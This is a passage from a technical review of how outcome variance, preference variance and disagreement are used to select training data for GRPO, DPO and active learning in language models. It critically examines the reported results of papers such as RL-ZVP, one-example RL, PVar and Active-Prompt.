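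Le also compared the methods with a similar budget of responses, and RL-ZVP beat dynamic sampling by 20 points on the larger model. This gap is weak evidence about the value of unanimous groups, because dynamic sampling used up its budget after 32 updates, while RL-ZVP made 1,056. Dynamic sampling made so few updates because the starting model produced mixed groups for only about 2% of the DAPO problems.

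On an easier set of 20,000 problems, RL-ZVP beat GRPO by 1.6 points with the smaller model and 3.2 with the larger one. About 30% of the larger model's groups were unanimous at the start of that run, compared with nearly 99% on the DAPO problems. This smaller gain would be expected if the benefit comes from unanimous groups.

Ablations on the smaller model used three of the benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
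|---|---|
| Full RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| All-correct groups only | 47.8% |
| All-wrong groups only | 47.3% |
| Fixed advantage of +1 or −1 | 46.9% |
| Plain GRPO | 46.8% |
| Penalty of −αHₜ in all-wrong groups | 46.6% |

The fixed advantage gained almost nothing over GRPO, so the benefit depends on the entropy weighting. It also depends on α, with accuracy at 49.9% for α = 0.1, but 46.8% for 0.05 and 45.8% for 0.3. Some of this variation must be chance, because α = 0.001, which is practically plain GRPO, reached 47.8%. For most benchmarks, Le reported each run's score from the checkpoint that did best on that benchmark, which inflates the scores of every method.

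RL-ZVP did less well in a test by other researchers. In *Beyond Entropy*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct on four maths benchmarks and three others. RL-ZVP averaged 60.7%, GRPO 62.5% and DAPO 63.8%. RL-ZVP and GRPO tied at 61.0% on the maths benchmarks, but RL-ZVP was 7.8 and 4.7 points behind on two tests of scientific and general knowledge. Le, by contrast, had found RL-ZVP 2.4 points ahead of GRPO in average accuracy on coding, knowledge, science and logic. The two tests used different models and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but RL-ZVP's advantage doesn't hold in every setting.

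### Which steps deserve the credit?

Reinforcing answers that are already right can make a model's responses less varied without making them more accurate. RL-ZVP partly guards against this by shrinking the reward for a token to zero as the model becomes certain of it. In Le's run on the larger model, entropy fell sharply at first but levelled off after about 300 updates. If responses become more alike, fewer groups will contain both right and wrong answers later in training.

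Penalising a wrong answer is riskier, because the verifier doesn't identify the step that failed. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, measured how much correct reasoning would also be penalised. They had another language model judge each step of a GRPO-trained model's responses to 500 MATH problems, without showing it whether the final answer was right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers to be locally correct and 6.6% of the steps in right answers to be wrong. Both figures depend on how reliable its judgements are.

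Plain GRPO also rewards or penalises whole responses, but its advantages within a group sum to zero. If all eight responses begin with the same correct step, the rewards and penalties for that step roughly cancel. When all eight are wrong, RL-ZVP has no rewards to cancel the penalties, so the correct step becomes less likely.

Entropy weighting may not make this worse, even though it puts the heaviest penalties on the tokens the model was surest of. A token with a probability near 1 has a log-probability gradient near zero, so the penalty barely moves it. The exception is an unlikely token sampled where the model was nearly certain, which may well be a mistake. Gradient size could also explain why the version with a penalty of −αHₜ did badly, since it puts the heaviest penalties on uncertain tokens, whose gradients are usually larger.

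Other researchers have looked for better evidence about individual steps. Xu and colleagues compare the probability of each token with and without the reference answer in the prompt. A large drop when the answer is included suggests that the token is a mistake. To check this, they found the first token in a response whose probability fell to a tenth or less, then sampled 16 new continuations from that point. About 48% were correct, compared with 57% when the cut-off was any drop. Their method averaged 70.2% across the benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for GRPO.

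Even a reliable penalty can't show the model what to do instead. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) addresses this in distillation, where a stronger model guides a weaker one. When all of the weaker model's responses to a prompt are wrong, the method also trains it on correct solutions written by the stronger model.

If responses with the same outcome differ in quality, a finer score can turn a unanimous group into a mixed one. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives robots 1 point for completing a task plus up to 0.2 for doing it cleanly, for example without striking nearby objects, so every success still outscores every failure. On four simulated tasks, with five seeds each, the method needed up to 56% fewer attempts to reach a target success rate. This works only if cleaner attempts also tend to be more successful.

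### Training on the hardest tenth

The results so far concern algorithms that change how unanimous groups count. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) instead kept ordinary GRPO and changed which prompts it trained on. They estimated the starting model's success rate on each prompt from five responses for GSM8K and ten for a puzzle about tracking objects as people swap them. They then trained on one tenth of the prompts: those with the lowest success rates (hard), those with the highest (easy), those nearest the median (medium), or a random sample. All runs used the same number of updates and responses.

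The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Object tracking | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

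Hard prompts did best in all six comparisons. They beat easy prompts by about 30 points on the Qwen models, but random selection is the more useful baseline. Hard prompts beat random selection by 1.1 to 4.7 points on GSM8K. The margins on object tracking were larger, but each subset there had only 12 prompts. The model trained on hard prompts also solved six of 15 competition problems within eight attempts, compared with five for the untrained model, but this test is too small to add much evidence.

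Ranking by variance would have discarded many of these hard prompts. For Qwen3-4B, 409 of 1,000 GSM8K problems had at most one correct response out of five, so the hardest tenth were probably mostly problems with no correct responses. Those problems had zero measured outcome variance, like the easiest ones. Yet 34% of the groups from the hard subset were mixed during training, compared with 4% from the easy subset.

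Five responses are often too few to detect a low success rate. A problem with p = 0.1 has a 59% chance of producing no correct response in five attempts. Hard prompts also become more useful as the model improves. If a prompt starts at p = 0.1, its outcome variance rises until p reaches 0.5, then falls back to its starting level at p = 0.9. A prompt that starts at p = 0.9 has the same initial variance, but that variance only falls as the model improves. The runs made 1,000 updates with one prompt each, so those on GSM8K went through the 747 chosen problems about 1.3 times. The success rate on a problem therefore rose mainly because the model had trained on other problems.

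Mixed groups still matter in this account. Across models and subsets, the share of mixed groups explained about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy gains (R² = 0.66). But variance measured once, at the start, fails to predict which groups will be mixed later. "Medium" here means close to the median success rate, which may be far from 0.5, and the medium subset produced fewer mixed groups than the hard one in all six comparisons. Its weak results therefore don't show that p = 0.5 is a poor choice.

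The method from Pikus and colleagues reduces training but not labelling, because it measures difficulty by counting correct responses and so needs a reference answer for every prompt in the unlabelled pool. They present it as a way to save on annotation by buying answers for only the most useful tenth of the pool, but that would require a measure that works without answers, such as disagreement among responses.

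### Training on a single example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set much further, to one maths problem. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and generated eight responses to each copy. Training on the best single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems that included that one.

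To rank the problems, they first trained on the whole set, recorded the model's accuracy on each problem in every epoch, and took the variance of those accuracies. This "historical variance" differs from outcome variance because it measures change over time. A problem with accuracies of 0, 0, 1 and 1 in four epochs has a historical variance of 0.25, even though the responses in each group were all wrong or all right. A problem with a steady accuracy of 0.5 has zero historical variance but the maximum outcome variance.

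The ranking turned out to be a poor guide to single examples:

| Rank by historical variance (of 1,209) | Best MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% |
| 2 | 70.6% |
| 7 | 64.0% |
| 13 | 74.4% |
| 605 | 71.8% |
| 606 | 64.4% |
| 1,201 | 71.4% |
| 1,207 | 54.0% |
| 1,208 | 45.0% |
| 1,209 | 72.2% |

Wang and colleagues ranked problems by variance, and the eight they tested from the top 17 averaged 68.4%. The four ranked 605, 606, 1,201 and 1,209 averaged 70.0%, and the problem ranked last did better than the one ranked second. Only the problems ranked 1,207 and 1,208 did much worse. One had an incorrect reference answer and the other was too difficult, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

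The top-ranked problem provides a more direct test, because its reference answer, 12.8, is imprecise. The true value is about 12.7. Changing the reference answer to 12.7 raised the untrained model's success rate from about 6% to about 58%, and the outcome variance from 0.06 to 0.24. The final accuracy was 74.8% with 12.8 and 73.4% with 12.7.

However, much of the improvement had little to do with the problem. An entropy bonus, which encourages varied output, raised accuracy to 63.4% by itself, with no reward for correct answers. Training can also teach the model to put its answer in the expected format, which accounts for a large part of the gain from some examples and from the full set. If training on a problem raises accuracy only to 64%, the reward for solving it has therefore added almost nothing. Training on the problems ranked 605, 1,201 and 1,209 still raised accuracy well above that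 level.

Historical variance was more useful for choosing a small set. With the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, training on the 16 highest-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 40.2% for 16 random problems and 42.8% for all 1,209. The random set was a single draw, and training on just one problem also reached 40.2%.

The model's accuracy on the one problem it trained on, the top-ranked one, levelled off at a near-perfect level before step 100, but its average benchmark accuracy rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Rare failures could account for this, because at a success rate of 0.99, about 10 of the 128 groups of responses in each batch would still contain a mistake. Without the entropy bonus, which keeps the responses varied, test accuracy improved little after step 150.

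### Pairing a rare success with a rare failure

GRPO gives rare outcomes large advantages. In a group of eight responses, a lone correct one gets an advantage of about 2.65, and a lone incorrect one gets about −2.65. *Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to build a training set of two prompts. The model solves one of them about one time in eight and fails the other about one time in eight, so training reinforces the rare successes on the first and discourages the rare failures on the second.

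The large advantage applies to only one response, so it doesn't make the whole update larger. The absolute advantages add up to 5.3 in a group with one rare outcome and 8 in an evenly split group. About a third of the groups from either prompt would also have the same outcome for every response.

Pang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the pair and compared it with the two problems that had the highest historical variance. They also changed the scores before normalisation, giving an incorrect response −100 instead of 0, and called the result Weighted GRPO. The table shows Pass@8 on AIME 2025, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts:

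| Training | Pass@8 |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5% |
| GRPO, 1,209 problems | 25.2% |
| GRPO, two highest-variance problems | 16.8% |
| GRPO, easy–hard pair | 16.3% |
| Weighted GRPO, highest-variance problem and the hard problem | 19.8% |
| Weighted GRPO, easy–hard pair | 22.2% |

Training on the new pair barely improved the model's score, from 21.5% to 22.2%, while training on the high-variance pair lowered it to 16.8%. Pang and colleagues emphasise the gap between the two trained models, but most of that gap comes from the drop caused by the high-variance pair. With ordinary GRPO, the new pair did no better than the high-variance one.

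The weighting shouldn't explain the difference either. Scoring an incorrect response −100 multiplies both the distance between right and wrong and the standard deviation by 101, so the factor cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents exact cancellation, but it changes the advantages by only a few parts in a million. Pang and colleagues acknowledge the cancellation but credit the weighting with better numerical stability. The 5.9-point gap between two nearly identical algorithms more likely reflects chance or some other difference between the runs. It is larger than the 5.4-point gap in the main comparison.

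The pairs differ in source as well as in success rate. Both high-variance problems came from the set of 1,209, but the hard problem in the new pair came from AIME 2025, the same competition as the test. Pang and colleagues removed that problem from the test set, but the model had still trained on a question of the same style and level. Keeping the AIME problem but replacing the easy problem with the highest-variance one gave 19.8%, about halfway between the two main results.

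Three more easy–hard pairs scored between 23.3% and 27.7%, and two more high-variance pairs scored 16.2% and 17.1%. On AMC23, another maths competition, the four easy–hard pairs scored between 81.3% and 84.3%, compared with about 78% for the high-variance pairs and 75.0% for the untrained model. A pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance alone. However, every easy–hard pair took its hard problem from AIME 2025 and used Weighted GRPO, and the high-variance pairs did neither. The gain may therefore come from training on competition problems instead of from combining rare successes with rare failures.

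## Does variance identify useful preference data?

A verifier can check a maths answer, but not a condolence letter or a travel plan. For tasks like writing these, developers usually collect preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Preference variance (PVar) extends outcome variance to such data.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Most methods that learn from preference pairs assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each response y has a reward r(y), and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

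P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

The older approach fits a reward model to the pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to raise its score, with a KL penalty of strength β. Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023 to avoid both steps. The best policy under the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives, up to a constant shared by all responses to the prompt,

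r̂(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

This "implicit reward" is high if the policy is more likely than the reference model to give that response. DPO puts implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded choices more probable. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected one y_r, the update is proportional to

β(1 − p̂)(s(y_c) − s(y_r)),

where p̂ = σ(r̂(y_c) − r̂(y_r)) and s is the log-probability gradient. The update shrinks as the policy comes to agree with the recorded choice. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero, every p̂ is 0.5 and every pair has the same weight.

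### What PVar measures

In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues define a prompt's PVar as the variance of P(y₁ preferred to y₂) over pairs of responses drawn from the policy. Implicit rewards change during training, so in practice they take rewards from a fixed external reward model. They sample n responses, compute the preference probability pᵢⱼ for every ordered pair, and estimate

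PVar = Σ (pᵢⱼ − ½)² / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j.

The average is exactly ½ because pᵢⱼ and pⱼᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose the reward model gives four responses 0, 0, 2 and 2. Eight of the 12 ordered pairs combine a 0 with a 2, and their probabilities (0.881 or 0.119) lie 0.381 from ½. The other four pairs are ties, so PVar is 8 × 0.381²/12, or about 0.097. With rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2, only six pairs have different rewards, and PVar falls to about 0.073. The largest reward gap is 2 in both cases, so ranking prompts by that gap would treat them alike. If all the rewards are equal, PVar is zero and no response is preferred to another. *BEACON* (2025) excludes such prompts from its DPO experiments.

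With only two possible rewards, PVar is outcome variance in different units. If a share p of responses earns the higher reward and the gap is d, then in large samples

PVar = 2p(1 − p)(σ(d) − ½)².

More generally, PVar is about one eighth of the reward variance when the differences are small. When they are large, σ levels off, so a single terrible response affects PVar less than it affects reward variance. Both measures depend on reward differences and not on absolute rewards, since adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. DPO also depends only on reward differences, which Guo and colleagues give as their reason for preferring PVar, but this doesn't distinguish it from reward variance. PVar depends on the reward model's scale. Doubling the scores in the first example raises it from 0.097 to 0.155.

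### The gradient bound

Guo and colleagues adapt the vanishing-gradient theorem of Razin, Zhou and colleagues to DPO. For a given prompt,

‖∇L_DPO‖ ≤ 8βLγ · PVar^(1/3),

where L_DPO is the loss that DPO minimises, and L and γ again stand for response length and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. If PVar falls by a factor of eight, the limit halves.

The proof splits pairs by whether their preference probability is within a distance c of ½. For pairs within c, the contributions of the two response orders nearly cancel, because swapping the responses reverses the update but barely changes its weight. These pairs contribute at most 4βLγc. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining pairs are at most a fraction PVar/c² of the total, so they contribute at most 4βLγ · PVar/c². Choosing c = (2 PVar)^(1/3) minimises the sum of the two bounds and gives a constant of about 7.56, which the theorem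 rounds up to 8.

The cancellation only works if the two responses are interchangeable. They are in the proof, which draws both at random from the policy, but in real DPO data a judge has already decided which one is better. For example, all implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so PVar computed from them is zero for every prompt. The theorem would then imply that DPO has no gradient, yet DPO learns from this starting point.

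A version of the argument survives for the external reward model. If judges choose y₁ over y₂ with probability p*, the average DPO update is

β E[(p* − p̂)(s(y₁) − s(y₂))],

where y₁ and y₂ are now unlabelled draws. With p̂ = ½, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the length of this first update to β√PVar times the root-mean-square length of s(y₁) − s(y₂), where PVar is computed from p*. Prompts with little preference variance then contribute little because near-ties get nearly random labels, which cancel on average.

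Labels in the main experiments are deterministic because the response with the highest reward is always chosen, even if it leads by only a hundredth of a point. Such a pair starts with the same weight as any other, so low PVar doesn't guarantee a small update, but it does mean that the label may rest on a meaningless difference. If selecting high-PVar data helps, more reliable labels are therefore a likelier explanation than larger gradients.

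A further theorem replaces the policy's PVar with the external estimate and adds three error terms inside the cube root:

- the largest difference between the implicit and external rewards
- the largest error in the external reward model
- the distance between the current policy and the one that generated the samples

The reward terms are worst cases over all possible responses. In the four-response example, the first term alone would add at least 2 to the bound at the start of training, even after centring the scores. PVar can't exceed 0.25, so a bound that large can't distinguish one prompt from another.

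### Top, random and bottom halves

The case for PVar therefore rests on experiments. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on prompts from UltraFeedback (about 60,000 instructions) and Chatbot Arena Conversations (33,000 real user conversations). They sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and paired the best with the worst. In separate runs, they trained on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, a random half, and the half with the lowest PVar.

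AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4-Turbo picks a model's answers over reference answers on 805 prompts. The table gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4-Turbo's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts.

| Model and prompts | AlpacaEval: top | Random | Bottom | Arena-Hard: top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 31.0% | 30.7% |
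| Llama, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% | 30.0% | 28.8% | 29.2% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% | 19.6% | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| Mistral, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% | 20.4% | 18.0% | 16.7% |

The top half beat the random half by an average of 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.7 on Arena-Hard. The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so most of the individual gaps could be due to chance. But the top half led in all eight comparisons, and it led again when Guo and colleagues reduced β from 0.1 to 0.01, so the gain is probably real. It is small compared with the effect of DPO itself. Llama started at 24.8% on AlpacaEval. Training on a random half of UltraFeedback added about 10 points, and choosing the top half instead added another 1.3.

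The random half beat the bottom half by only 0.65 points on AlpacaEval and by almost nothing on Arena-Hard. If a prompt's value rose steadily with PVar, the random half should have scored about midway between the top and bottom halves.

Another experiment compared PVar with the reward gap, a common baseline that keeps the prompts with the largest reward difference between any two responses. Across two other datasets and reward models of three sizes, PVar did better in all six comparisons, by an average of 1.1 points in length-controlled win rate. Its lead was 0.4 and 0.5 points with the largest reward model, 2.1 and 1.7 with the middle one, and 1.1 and 0.9 with the smallest. These figures don't support Guo and colleagues' claim that PVar's advantage widens with the smallest, least reliable model. The experiment had no random control.

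### The top tenth of UltraFeedback

The most striking result comes from training Llama on the preference pairs supplied with UltraFeedback, using only the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar:

| Training data | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Top 10% by PVar | 34.3% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| All pairs, best checkpoint | 32.5% | 36.5% | 29.1% |
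| All pairs, final | 32.5% | 36.4% | 28.8% |

A tenth of the labels was therefore enough to match the full set and perhaps slightly exceed it. But Guo and colleagues didn't compare it with a random tenth, so the result doesn't show that PVar was responsible. Training for fewer updates might have produced the same result. With batches of 32 and two passes through about 60,000 prompts, the full run takes fewer than 4,000 updates. They tested it every 2,000 updates, so the "best checkpoint" was the better of two. The small run took fewer than 400 updates, and they never tested the full run that early.

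They also describe the labels as human annotations, but *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes UltraFeedback as AI feedback, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) sorts its pairs by their GPT-4 scores. The result therefore doesn't directly measure a saving in human labour. PVar was computed from Llama's own responses rather than the labelled ones. Selection required about 300,000 Llama responses, so it would reduce labelling but require more generation.

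### Which two responses?

Choosing a prompt does not determine which of its responses to pair. One approach favours pairs with a large gap in reward-model score, because their labels are more likely to be right. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead favours pairs with a small gap in implicit reward, because DPO gives them larger updates.

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two gaps by subtracting the implicit gap from the reward model's gap. A high value identifies a clear preference that the policy hasn't yet learned. The method ignores the sign of both gaps to guard against bad labels. In one example from the paper, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the policy's implicit reward was 5.5 higher for the correct one.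 The signed difference would be 11.7, which would make this badly labelled pair look extremely valuable, but the unsigned difference is only 0.7, below the dataset's average of 1.3. On two models, training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure beat training on a uniform sample or on pairs chosen by either simpler rule.

Once a preference pair is clear enough, the size of the gap between its responses may matter little. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, trained a vision-language model only on pairs above a minimum gap. Pairs with the widest gaps gave an average score of 61.0, randomly chosen pairs 60.8 and pairs with the narrowest gaps 60.0. In a separate test, selecting pairs by the outcome of each response lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 81.1% to 75.8%, while scoring responses against a detailed checklist raised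 it to 82.7%. A difference in outcome therefore isn't enough to make a good preference pair. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, studied online DPO, where the current policy generates the responses. They found that selecting pairs with a rule based on entropy and implicit reward gaps gave no consistent gain over selecting them at random.

PVar also ignores how good the responses are. Rewards of −10, −10, −8 and −8 give the same PVar as 0, 0, 2 and 2. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the data must include high-reward responses, because DPO has no direct signal to raise the probability of a good response that never appears in a pair. The lowest-reward response may not be the best choice for the rejected one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends a rejected response about two standard deviations below the average reward, and approximates this by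 taking the lowest-reward response of five random samples. Guo and colleagues' pairs happen to follow that rule.

### Agreement among judges

DMAPO, Yao and colleagues' method, seems to use variance in the opposite way, because it keeps only responses on which evaluators agree. Mistral-7B generated four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another model, Qwen3-8B, scored each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth could subtract up to 0.15 for flaws. DMAPO labels a response desirable if all three scores are at least 7 and undesirable if all are at most 4, but in both cases the variance of the scores must be below 2.5. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses met these criteria.

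Yao and colleagues trained on these with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and IFEval tests instructions that a program can check:

| Training data for Mistral-7B | Examples | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.41 | 52.7% |
| Random responses | 1,871 | 7.10 | 52.8% |
| Score limits, no variance limit | 4,297 | 7.24 | 53.6% |
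| Same, reduced to equal size | 1,871 | 7.20 | 53.3% |
| Full DMAPO | 1,871 | 7.50 | 57.3% |

The advantage over random data is clear, but the effect of the variance limit is puzzling. Three scores between 7 and 10 have a variance of at most 2, or 3 with Bessel's correction. Their variance can exceed 2.5 only if the scores split almost to the extremes, as 7, 7 and 10 do. The limit should therefore remove few responses, yet it reportedly removed more than half. The gains were also uneven. Mistral's MT-Bench score for maths fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and Llama-3.1-8B's overall score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

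DMAPO doesn't contradict PVar, because disagreement among judges is a different quantity from variation among responses. Suppose three judges score two responses to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Scores for response A | Scores for response B | Difference between average scores | Disagreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 9, 9 | 2, 2, 2 | 7 | None |
| 2 | 9, 9, 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | None |
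| 3 | 9, 5, 1 | 1, 5, 9 | 0 | High |

Prompt 1 provides a clear preference pair. Prompt 2 has no preference to learn, though DMAPO would keep both responses as good examples. On prompt 3, the judges disagree about which response is better, and DMAPO would discard both. PVar based on the first judge alone would rank prompt 3 at least as high as prompt 1, since that judge scores the two responses 9 and 1.

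A trainer can therefore look for pairs where the responses differ but the judges agree. DMAPO's data contain 742 such pairs, each with one desirable and one undesirable response to the same prompt. DPO on these pairs scored 7.35 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.08 for DPO on 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. The responses in the two datasets came from different sources, though, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

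### Errors that judges share

Agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that they are right. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each judge's error into a part shared by the whole panel and an independent part. For J judges with equally variable independent errors,

variance of the panel's average error = Var(shared) + Var(independent)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(independent).

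The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula. Suppose three judges' errors have a shared variance of 0.9 and an independent variance of 0.3 each. Their average has an error variance of 1.0, and their expected disagreement is 0.2. Three judges with no shared error and an independent variance of 3 each have the same error variance when averaged, but ten times the disagreement. If all the judges overrate confident-sounding answers, filtering by agreement will keep those answers.

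Analyzing the judges' scores alone cannot detect a bias the whole panel shares. A panel that overrates confident answers by one point produces the same scores as an accurate panel would if those answers really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a verifier, or further assumptions about the judges' errors.

In tests on real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that averaging four judges from three model families reduced error only about as much as averaging 1.5 independent judges would. They measured error against another reward model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors the judges share, so the judges may be somewhat more independent than this result suggests.

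Another experiment used DPO on the prompts where judges disagreed most. Across three seeds, scores from a separate judge were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 higher than with training on random prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is −0.023 to 0.069, so it is unclear whether the selection helped.

### Creating variance by changing the prompt

If a model's responses to a prompt are all equally good, a trainer can make the prompt harder instead of discarding it. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* applies this to GRPO with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a judge model scores from 0 to 100. These scores rarely tie, and because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, responses split evenly between 90 and 91 get the same advantages as responses split evenly between 0 and 100. Trivial differences in scoring can therefore produce as large an update as substantial ones.

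At the start of each pass through the data, a tutor model compares two responses from the current policy. If it finds no difference in quality, it adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric. One prompt asked for a friendly email telling an employee that company policy requires a doctor's note for absences of more than two days. Every response scored 100. The tutor added a requirement to name the policy, and scores on the original criteria then averaged 92.5 with a standard deviation of 14.9. This variation created a training signal, but perhaps not a useful one, because the prompt never gave the policy's name and a response that scored 100 left a placeholder for it.

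The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, Qwen3-8B as the tutor and judge, and 4,000 user prompts. The average over five instruction-following measures was 49.1 before training, 50.5 after training on fixed prompts and 52.0 with the tutor. Another comparison kept the method of adding requirements but changed how the trainer chose which prompts to modify:

| Prompts modified | Average over three benchmarks |
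|---|---|
| Those the tutor selects | 43.2 |
| A random 28% | 42.8 |
| Those with a score standard deviation below 3 | 42.5 |
| All | 42.1 |

Selecting by low variance did slightly worse than selecting at random. The prompts the tutor selected did have lower variance, with an average standard deviation of 6.2, compared with 10.0 for the rest. But a cutoff of 3 would leave many of the tutor's selections unchanged, so a different cutoff might have done better. The performance gaps are also small, and the reported standard errors reflect repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

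## Can disagreement decide which examples people should label?

The methods described so far need a score for each response, from an answer key, a reward model or a judge. Without scores, a trainer can't compute success rates or pick out the hardest questions as Pikus and colleagues did. The trainer can still measure how much a model's answers disagree with one another.

In active learning, a model picks a small batch of unlabelled examples, people label them, and the model trains on the results before picking the next batch (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025). *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* reports their survey of 144 people who work on language processing, which covers 33 recent projects with human annotators. Most of these projects used uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the model is least sure about. Of the 33 respondents who reported on these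 projects, 28 would use active learning again, but doubts about whether it cuts costs had persisted since a similar survey in 2009.

### A committee of models

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee in 1992. The method trains several models on the same labelled examples. People then label the new examples on which the models disagree most. All the models fit the existing labels, so where they disagree, those labels don't determine the answer, and a new label will show that some of the models are wrong. In two simple learning problems, the error fell exponentially with the number of labels. With randomly chosen examples, it fell much more slowly, as an inverse power of that number.

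Repeated responses from one language model form a weaker committee than separately trained models do. The responses all come from the same parameters, so the same mistake can appear in every one without any disagreement. A separately trained model might not make that mistake, although models trained on similar data often make the same errors. One model's responses can also disagree when there is nothing to learn from a label, such as when the task is to pick a random number from 1 to 10.

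### Uncertainty that a label would reduce

In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues formalised this distinction as Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). Their method considers many possible settings θ of a model's parameters, each weighted by how well it fits the labels so far. The score for an example x with unknown label y is

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction of each θ),

where H is entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the right parameters were known, so a label can't reduce it. The difference is the amount of information that the label is expected to give about θ.

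Suppose four equally weighted models predict the answer to a yes-or-no question:

| Probability of "yes" from each model | Entropy of average prediction | Average entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total uncertainty, but a label would show which models are right only in the second. In the third, the score is zero even if the correct answer is "no".

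With only one model, the average prediction is that model's prediction, so the two terms are equal and every example scores zero. Responses from a single model therefore show its total uncertainty but not how much of that uncertainty a label would remove. This matters less for maths questions, which have one correct answer, than for preferences, where people may disagree.

### Active-Prompt

*Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Active-Prompt, an early version of this approach for language models. People write out solutions to a few questions, and these worked examples go at the start of every test prompt. The method doesn't train the model.

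To choose the questions, Active-Prompt collects k = 10 answers to each of up to 1,000 candidates and counts the number of distinct answers, h. The disagreement score is

u = h/k.

A question scores 0.1 if its ten answers are identical and 1 if they are all different. For GSM8K, a person solved the eight highest-scoring questions. In the control, the same person solved randomly chosen questions using the same procedure.

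| Model | Worked examples | GSM8K | Average over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | Standard set from earlier work | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| | Random questions | 78.6% | 79.4% |
| | Highest disagreement | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| | Highest answer entropy | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | Standard set from earlier work | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| | Random questions | 63.9% | 71.8% |
| | Highest disagreement | 73.2% | 74.9% |
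| | Highest answer entropy | 71.1% | 75.3% |

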